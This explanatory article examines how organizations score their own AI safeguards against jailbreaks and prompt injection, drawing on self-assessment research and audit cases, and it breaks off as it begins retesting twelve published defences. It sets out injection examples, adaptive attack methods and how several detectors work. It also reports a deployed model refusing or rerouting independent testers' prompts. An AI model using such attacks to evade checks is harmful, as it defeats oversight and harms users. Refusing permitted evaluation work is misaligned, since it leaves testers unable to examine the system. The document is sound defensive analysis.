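# How organizations judge their own AI safeguards against external alternatives

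## What in-house AI safeguards are and how they are scored

AI safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing an AI system or hijacking it. They include filters on inputs and outputs, refusals trained into the model, and permission checks on the system's actions. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a language model reads files, browses the web and takes actions for a user) build many of these themselves. A safeguard counts as in-house when the organization that built it also relies on it, or sells the system it protects. That organization usually also tests the safeguard and decides whether it is good enough or whether an outside product would be better. When an organization judges its own work this way, how far to trust its verdict depends a good deal on what it measured.

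Most of the testing concerns two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, for example by rewording a request for malicious code until the chatbot complies. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter that has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, where one candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm a particular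 user, by deleting files or sending private data to a stranger.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by making the database engine keep commands apart from data. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text it is given, whatever the source, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If that is right, nobody can permanently certify a safeguard against it, but its owner can measure how often attacks get through and how often the safeguard stops something harmless.

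### Where a safeguard can sit

The easiest place to add a safeguard is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation. An airline might tell its booking assistant to treat anything a customer attaches as information and never as an order. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its chat site improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with running the model without a system prompt. But the model receives these instructions as text, so an attacker can try to counter them with text of their own.

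Developers also train resistance into the model itself, so that a chatbot declines to write a fake bank email even without a filter. This resistance has improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an Anthropic chart and figures showing that, on one prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5.

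A guard, which much of the literature calls a "detector" or "classifier", is a separate model or rule set that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. For example, a guard can drop anything that looks like a prompt injection before it reaches an email assistant, or withhold a customer-service bot's draft reply if it contains someone's card number. Safeguards around a model can also differ between customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

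The last kind of safeguard is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, a banking app can require the customer to confirm every transfer, whatever the assistant proposes. David C wants designers to put most of their effort into such rules, and cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It says that while a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant could then not move money while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger couldn't. Some safeguards fit more than one category, such as the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, where a classifier makes permission decisions.

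A safeguard score applies to a whole set-up, not to the model alone. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion*, a blog essay, describes an experiment called Ghostcommit in which researchers gave one Claude Sonnet model the same booby-trapped file in different coding programs. According to the essay, the model refused ten times out of ten in Claude Code and complied ten times out of ten in two rival programs. The account is second-hand and the runs are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be sampling noise. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 also vary by set-up. VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

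### Keep, buy, borrow or combine

An organization with an in-house safeguard can keep it, replace it with an external alternative (a safeguard from someone else that could do the same job), or run several safeguards together. Some external alternatives cost money, while others are free. For example, Meta gives away its Prompt Guard models, and Liu (2026) compared fifteen released guards in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

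Combining two guards helps when they fail on different attacks. Suppose each guard misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1% of attacks and flags just under 2% of harmless items. But there is little reason to expect guards trained on the same public collections to fail on different attacks, and Nasr and colleagues still got through when they stacked several guards. Combining different kinds of safeguards is more promising. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) recommends pairing a broad guard with checks on the action that the agent is about to take, since an attack whose text looks harmless may still require an unusual action.

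Buying a safeguard doesn't remove the problem of self-assessment either, because sellers also score their own products. David C advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and prefers suppliers who understand how theirs reduces it. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, warns customers against overconfidence in weak public test sets. The warning seems right, but HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the remedy it recommends, which is independent companies like itself.

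### Three rates and three sums

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a safeguard lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags or blocks. The attack success rate usually describes a whole system, while the other two rates can describe a guard alone. An injection that gets past the guard counts as a miss, but the attack may still fail because the model doesn't follow the injection. Most guards give each item a score between 0 and 1, and the owner picks the threshold above which the guard blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, because a guard could get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

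Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attacker could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard (p = 1%, K = 100), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The same formula explains why two published attack success rates often can't be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 responses per harmful request, while the older one got one. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Many studies define the attack success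 rate as the share of goals reached within some number of tries, and that number varies between studies. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model 160 requests without a jailbreak and drew 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, with a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% from one response per request.

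Real attempts are not independent, though. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because targets differ. Some attacks almost never work, however often they are repeated, and a few work readily, so the early tries use up most of the easy successes. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and an owner who publishes rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts tells the reader much more than one who publishes a single number.

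If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the p at which that chance drops to 5%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Counting each scenario as one trial, the upper limit is 3/129, or 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would get in about 90% of the time, so the test result alone doesn't support the headline. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a success, and even then it would apply only to attacks like those in the sample, not to new kinds devised after the release.

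The third calculation shows what happens when attacks are rare. An office runs 100,000 documents through a guard, and 10 of them contain attacks. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the guard catches 9 of the attacks but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless documents. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and whoever has to read the alarms will soon stop reading them carefully. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for real alarms to equal false ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a guard that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the documents correctly, compared with about 99% for this one.

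Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. *PromptShield* (2025) applies the argument to prompt injection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, quantify it for a guard they trained themselves. With no change to the guard, the share of its alarms that were real fell from 89% when one input in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

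False alarms accumulate over a task, just as attack attempts do. Liu replayed harmless jobs from a benchmark for AI agents, averaging three or four tool outputs per job. One free guard flagged 30% of the outputs. Since a single flag can stop a job, that guard would have stopped 69% of the jobs.

### How an honest score misleads

None of what follows requires anybody to cheat.

The builders of a safeguard choose the attacks used to test it. Often they run a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written before anyone has seen the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence, as a determined person would. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study with tools from the AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I,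 tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against four families of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its request after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. An owner who had run only the fixed templates would have overestimated the models' robustness. Nasr and colleagues, who broke or badly weakened twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, hold that an evaluator should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that a test gives evidence of robustness only when those attempts fail.

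Tests also resemble the training data. The standard precaution is a held-out set, test cases that the builders keep away from so that they cannot tune to them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows that this may help little. Fomin trained guards on 18 public datasets and scored them by AUC, the chance that a guard ranks a random attack above a random harmless item. The AUC was 0.997 on a standard held-out set, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used as the test. The guard therefore ranked about 9 pairs in 100 wrongly, instead of fewer than 1. This is partly because a guard can learn to recognize where a text came from. If every item that reads like office email is harmless and every item that reads like a certain jailbreak collection is an attack, a guard can score well by recognizing style alone. Some owners acknowledge the problem. According to *Shattering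 the 99% Security Illusion*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 described two of its injection tests as splits of the training data, which did not show how the model would perform against novel attacks.

A repair can also look successful if a team tests it only on its own examples. Shire and Kim had a guard with an F1 score (a combined measure of catching attacks and avoiding false alarms) above 0.98 on held-out data, but it blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. They retrained it with 419 harmless prompts of the kind it confused with attacks. The false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless test prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public sources.

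If the owner uses the test set to choose a safeguard's threshold, the score will be inflated. Researchers do this too. Liu set each guard's threshold on the same harmless items used to report the results, and points out that this favours the guards because anyone deploying one must choose the threshold in advance. The choice is also unstable. Over five training runs of a single guard, the best threshold on Shire and Kim's validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 with almost no difference in the resulting F1, so the data gave little basis for choosing between these settings.

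Scoring also requires deciding which attacks succeeded, and at scale another model usually does this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. An organization comparing its own safeguard with a purchased one could choose between them based only on this judging error.

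Last, teams tend to stop testing when the result looks good. Suppose the true attack success rate is 3%, and a team tests in batches of 50 attacks until a batch has no successful attacks. After each batch that has one, the team makes a small change that has no effect. A single batch has a 22% chance of containing no successes, but the chance of at least one such batch in five is 71%. The team can then truthfully report zero successes in 50 attempts, but the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the rule assumes that the team fixed n beforehand and reported every batch.

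### What the owner has that outsiders lack

Owners should still test their own safeguards, because they have full access. An owner can read the guard's raw scores, switch off one layer to see whether the next one still blocks attacks, and make thousands of attempts without being banned. Nasr and colleagues are sceptical of self-reported robustness, but they tell researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, since whoever proposes a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

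An owner also knows its own traffic, and general tests are a poor substitute for that knowledge. The guard that flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs in Liu's replay flagged 67% on a second agent benchmark with different tools and a different data format, but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. A buyer could not have predicted the higher rates from a public score on web text. Liu recommends testing on the agent's own tool outputs, which usually only the company itself can do.

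An organization can also fix its own safeguard quickly. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal it. An organization that has those logs and controls the safeguard can change it the same day, while a customer using someone else's safeguard may have to wait for the next version.

### Testers in order of independence

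Testing is more independent when the owner has less say over which attacks the testers try and whether anyone learns the result. The table's rows run from least to most independent. A red team (people or programs assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses) can work in any of the first three rows.

| Tester | Who chooses the attacks | Who usually pays | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
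| The owner's own staff | The owner | The owner | Everything |
| A commissioned firm | The firm, within an agreed scope | The owner | What the contract allows |
| An invited body with inside access, such as a government institute | The body | Often the body itself | Much that is confidential, on the owner's terms |
| An open competition | The entrants | Organizers and sponsors, sometimes the owner | Mostly the system's responses |
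| An uninvited researcher | The researcher | An employer or funder with no tie to the owner | What anyone can download or buy |

The order of the rows is rough, because a test that the safeguard's owner commissions and pays an outside party to run can be harsher than a competition whose sponsor wrote the rules. Many results also belong in two rows. The attack benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 0.2% came from an outside security firm, Gray Swan, but Anthropic decided to publish the score in its system card. The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran drew more than 500 participants, but the paper reporting its results has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which build their own models.

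Outside testers usually have limited access to a company's safeguards. Liu, a researcher at a Japanese university whom the makers had not invited, could test only guards that had been released, and one maker still did not grant access. Liu's attacks were also static, meaning they did not adapt to the guards, so the detection rates are upper bounds. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not complete their tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8. On one benchmark this happened with every task, so the safeguards prevented the testers from examining the model at all.

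## How self-assessments outside AI fare when outsiders check them

AI safeguards are recent, and outsiders have checked only a few organizations' assessments of their own. Other fields have a longer record: psychologists have measured how people value things they have made, and auditors have inspected organizations that had already graded themselves. Some people sincerely overrate what they built, while others know its faults but report a good result because they profit from it. Better information might correct a sincere mistake, but it won't change the report of an auditor who needs the client's business next year.

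### Whether people overrate what they build

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, ran four experiments in which people assembled something simple and then bid their own money for it. In one, 52 students at an American university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected an identical ready-made one, then bid for the box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were all alike, so the builders weren't paying for something made to their own taste.

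In another experiment, with 106 people at a student centre, some folded a paper frog or crane and bid 23 cents for their own work. People who did not know who had folded these bid 5 cents for them, and a further group bid 27 cents for ones made by two experienced folders. The builders priced their own amateur work almost as highly as strangers priced expert work. But the builders did not have an expert's work next to their own, as a company does when it tries out a rival filter, and seeing it might have lowered their bids. A small check with 14 more students suggests that the builders weren't just sentimental. These students bid 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents for them.

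The experiment closest to a choice between building and buying used small Lego sets. Norton and colleagues paired 118 students and had each one bid in a sealed auction for both their own set and their partner's.

| What the bidder had done | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and taken it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

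Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own than for their partner's. Finishing also mattered with IKEA boxes. Among 39 students, those who completed a box bid $1.46, while those whom the experimenters stopped two steps from the end bid 59 cents, although they had all the parts. If software teams behave the same way, they will be fondest of a filter once they have finished it, which is also when someone is likely to ask them whether it is good enough.

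*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original result and points to a feeling of ownership as the cause. It is less clear how much the effect matters for safeguards. The bids were small and measured what people would pay, and someone can pay extra for their own paper frog while knowing that it is badly folded. Nobody asked the students to predict how much weight their boxes would hold, which would be closer to predicting how many attacks a filter will stop. Norton and colleagues also suggest that sharing the work among many contributors may weaken the attachment, and a team usually builds a company's safeguard.

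Engineers use the phrase "not invented here" for a team's belief that outsiders have nothing to teach it. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for signs of this belief in 50 project groups at one American corporation's research laboratory. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals listed the people they had talked to about work. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the groups they knew.

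Groups whose members had spent an average of one and a half to five years on the project scored between 4.8 and 4.9. Newer groups averaged 4.3, and groups with five years or more averaged 4.1. Katz and Allen fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T),

where T is the members' average number of years on the project. The T^0.27 term rises as people learn to work together. The exponential term falls, perhaps because the group loses touch with the rest of its field. The curve peaks where 0.27/T equals 0.10, at 2.7 years. It accounts for over 80% of the variation, but Katz and Allen had first smoothed the data by averaging neighbouring groups, which removes much of the scatter. In the unsmoothed ratings of the 30 groups with at least two and a half years together, the correlation with tenure was −0.39, so tenure accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

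Long-standing groups talked less to professionals outside the company, as the "not invented here" story predicts. They also talked less among themselves, although Katz and Allen had expected them to draw closer together. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline in performance mainly to this drop in communication. In the 1980 analysis, that explanation rests on two sets of 12 groups. More importantly, nobody asked the groups to evaluate an outside idea. A group may talk to fewer outsiders because it has a low opinion of them, or because its work has become routine. The study is therefore only weak evidence that teams misjudge other people's work, though it is decent evidence that their performance declines over time.

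Managers sometimes value outside knowledge more than knowledge from inside their own company. Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, studied Fresh Choice, a chain of salad-buffet restaurants that admired a small competitor called Zoopa and copied its restaurant design and approach to hiring. Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997 and could then learn from it freely, but its executives began to talk about Zoopa's food costs and waste instead. Within three months, all three general managers who had come from Zoopa had left.

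Xerox's own researchers began work on an internet document service in the mid-1990s. One executive called it an "ugly baby", and by 1999 Xerox had cut off its funding. When an outside firm, Impresse, appeared with a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to find out whether Xerox should partner with the firm or buy it.

Menon and Pfeffer offer two explanations. One is competition within the company, where praising a colleague's idea helps a rival for promotion, while learning from a competitor looks enterprising. They tested this by asking 110 business students to award bonuses of up to $100 to two imaginary hotel managers who had performed similarly. On average, the students gave $42 to the manager who had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain and $57 to the one who had copied a competitor. The other explanation is that insiders can see every flaw in an in-house product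 but only the finished version of a competitor's.

Menon and Pfeffer call their work exploratory, and nobody measured whether the outside ideas deserved the higher regard. The Xerox service really did lack proper log-in functions and have a poor interface. Menon and Pfeffer also surveyed 42 experienced managers, who rated learning from outsiders as more important than learning from insiders (4.3 against 3.9 out of 5). But the outsiders included customers, and few managers would give learning from customers a low rating. Later studies give the competition explanation more support. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found that people expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge and valued that knowledge less as a result.

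These findings are compatible because different people are doing the judging. An engineer who built a filter may overrate it, while a manager who hears about its false alarms every week may overrate an external product they have seen only in a sales demonstration. So an organization's verdict could err in either direction, depending on who gives it. There seems to be no controlled study in which teams rated their own AI filter against an external one, so the size of either bias is unknown. Perhaps the nearest work is *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), whose subtitle raises the possibility that helping to design an AI agent leads people to trust it too much.

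### Organizations that graded their own security

Defence contracting is a closer comparison to AI safeguards, because organizations there judge their own security and outsiders have then inspected it. About 200,000 private companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many hold sensitive but unclassified information. To handle it, a company must meet 110 security requirements or have a plan for meeting them. The company scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. A company that met none would score −203. A company that scores 90 could have four serious gaps or twenty minor ones.

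*Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), from the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General, summarizes five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. When bidding for work, these contractors had to attest that they met the cybersecurity requirements or would do so. The auditors consistently found that the officials in charge of the contracts had no process for verifying this.

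The gaps were often basic. In four of the five audits, the inspectors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at log-in. They also found contractors that were slow to find or fix network weaknesses (four audits) and contractors that did not produce and review records of user activity (three audits). The inspectors made 116 recommendations. As of October 2023, 24 were still open, some after as long as four years.

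The audits show that contractors' claims about their own security were unreliable, but they don't show how much contractors overstated it, and it is hard to derive an error rate for self-assessment from them. The inspectors chose requirements they considered especially critical. Their summary counts audits rather than contractors, so an audit of ten companies may appear in the tally because of only a few of them. The summary also doesn't compare any company's own score with the inspectors' findings, and three of the five audits came out before the department's 2020 rule on posting scores took effect.

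Since 2022 the inspector general has also helped the Department of Justice investigate five contractors suspected of knowingly misstating their compliance. All five had been slow to find or fix weaknesses, and four had not scanned their systems for malicious code. These companies were already under suspicion, so they are weak evidence about the typical contractor. The possible penalties are three times the government's losses plus up to $27,018 for each false claim, but they deter only companies that expect to be checked.

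CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, has commissioned several surveys on how ready contractors feel for inspection. The surveys measure confidence, so they don't show how accurate contractors' self-assessments are. CyberSheath also benefits whether the results show contractors to be worried or complacent.

To address this, the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three levels. Companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Companies with more sensitive information must meet the 110 requirements, and if the information relates to defence, an accredited outside firm must assess them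 every three years. Companies with the most critical information must meet 24 further requirements, and government assessors do the checking.

Outside assessment is expensive and hard to staff. The department estimated that one assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, and roughly three-quarters of the companies are small businesses. In March 2026 GAO found that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing the outside firms, so a contractor could pass an assessment by an improperly vetted firm.

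In July 2026 the department suspended the phase that requires outside assessment, on grounds of cost. That argument has some force for small suppliers, because an assessment near the top of the range could cost more than a contract earns. But the department will now rely for longer on the kind of self-assessment whose failures led it to create the programme.

Until April 2023, British government departments assessed their own cybersecurity. The government then introduced GovAssure, in which departments still assess their critical systems but independent reviewers check those assessments against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps, including weaknesses in basic controls. Officials have acknowledged to Parliament that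 the government had relied on departments' self-assessments. Some of the gaps may have appeared because the new framework is stricter than the old checks. Even so, ministers had been making decisions in the belief that security was better than the reviewers found it to be.

### Outsiders whom the assessed party pays

An outside assessor may not help if it depends on the organization it assesses. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The rules limit an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000,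 so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 240 plants to keep the existing audit system and changed it for the other 233. Those 233 plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund, raised by the researchers for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900.

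The researchers also arranged back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings unannounced, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare it with the new one.

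Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solids and droplets in the smoke from a boiler), but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors must have been making numbers up, because plants that aimed to stay just within the limit would have produced the same cluster in the colleges' readings. A reading slightly below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

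Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Auditors, like guards, are supposed to detect violations, so they too have a miss rate. About 44% of readings broke a limit and the auditors passed 29 of those 44 points, for a miss rate of roughly 65%. Under the new system, the miss rate was about 14%. Both figures assume that auditors rarely failed a reading that was within the limit.

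Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants where the client neither chose nor paid them. Better auditors signing up for the better-paid work therefore doesn't explain the change. Some shading remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

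About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system had also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took harsh action over small violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. It threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

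Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay and back-checks both seem to have helped, since reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their clients. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check.

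The American certification programme resembles the old Gujarat system in that the contractor hires and pays the outside assessor. Accreditation offers some protection, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified. Random back-checks by government assessors would more directly address the incentive this arrangement creates. They might also partly solve the cost problem, because a department that visits a random fifth of self-assessed contractors pays for far fewer assessments than one that requires them for every contractor.

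A paying client can also influence results without anyone inventing data. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, compared studies of school programmes listed in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that reviews the quality of education research. Studies that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned reported substantially larger average benefits than independent studies did. Wolf and colleagues also found evidence that the difference did not arise simply because the developers' programmes were better. A developer can get a flattering result honestly, for example by choosing schools that are keen on the programme or by leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned evaluators to programmes.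 However, the developers' position is closer to that of a company that commissions a test of its AI safeguard and then decides whether to publish the result.

### What does not carry over to AI safeguards

The colleges used the same methods as the auditors at the same chimneys, so a consistent gap between their pollution readings meant that the auditors' numbers were wrong. An attack success rate has no single right answer, because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try. If one red team gets past a filter 2% of the time and another 20%, both may have reported honestly. A back-checker could expose invented or selectively reported results by rerunning the original team's saved attacks, but would need fresh attacks to find out whether that team was any good at attacking. A different success rate on fresh attacks would be poor evidence of dishonesty.

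The interval between the test and the check also matters more for AI, because a developer can update a filter several times in two weeks, while a boiler barely changes in that time. The back-checker would need access to the exact version that the first team tested, which usually only the owner can provide.

The contractors' requirements are also easier to judge than an AI safeguard. An inspector can find out whether a company disables old accounts. Nobody has a list of 110 items that would make a chatbot resistant to jailbreaks, and a filter that satisfied such a list could still fail against an attack devised the following month. This difference makes the contractors' record more worrying for AI, because they were unreliable even on yes-or-no questions, and the owner of a safeguard has to estimate something much less definite.

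The Gujarat auditors' fraud, however, may have no close parallel in AI. They sold reports for less than the measurements cost, in a market where the regulator barely read what they filed. The experiment does not imply that security firms invent their results when an AI company hires them. A firm that wants to keep a client could do something subtler, such as agree to a scope that leaves out the most promising attacks, and a back-check limited to the same scope would not catch that.

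Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but only the plants with the most to lose changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports. Most companies that build their own AI filters have no regulator that tests them and could shut them down. For these companies, a more accurate test would mainly inform customers, and it would lead to a better filter only if enough customers were willing to leave.

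## Twelve published defences retested by other researchers

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, the researchers who invent safeguards for language models, which they usually call defences, mostly have no paying client to please, but their own results have held up badly too. In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences' builders had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

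### The defences and their first tests

Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to help the model tell the user's request from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material so the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO searches automatically for text that stops known jailbreaks when a developer adds it to the prompt.

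Another three train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign for prompt injection. Four more are guards: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. (How such guards compare as products is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a second model a small secret task along with the incoming text. If the model fails the task, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the outside material must have prompted them.

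*Meta-SecAlign*, *PIGuard* and *MELON* all report results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, chat messages, travel and banking, and some of what it reads contains injections. The benchmark supplies 629 test cases with ready-made attack texts, so running it as supplied is a static test. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that extra training reduced the model's attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9%.

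Other developers tested their defences differently. StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of answering the question. Data Sentinel tried hand-designed attacks and a standard automated one, and reported that almost none escaped detection.

### How the retesters attacked

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposes attacks, checks how well they do, and keeps and revises the promising ones. The first uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which small changes to the text would help. It needs inside access and is unreliable on language models, so the team used it only against RPO. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It gets five tries per session, with feedback after each, and training over many sessions strengthens whatever worked. The third is an automated search in which one model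 rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The fourth attack came from more than 500 people in the team's online contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but saw only a pseudonym for the model and did not know whether a defence was running.

For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to work. It used the original paper's benchmark where it could, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

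### What got through

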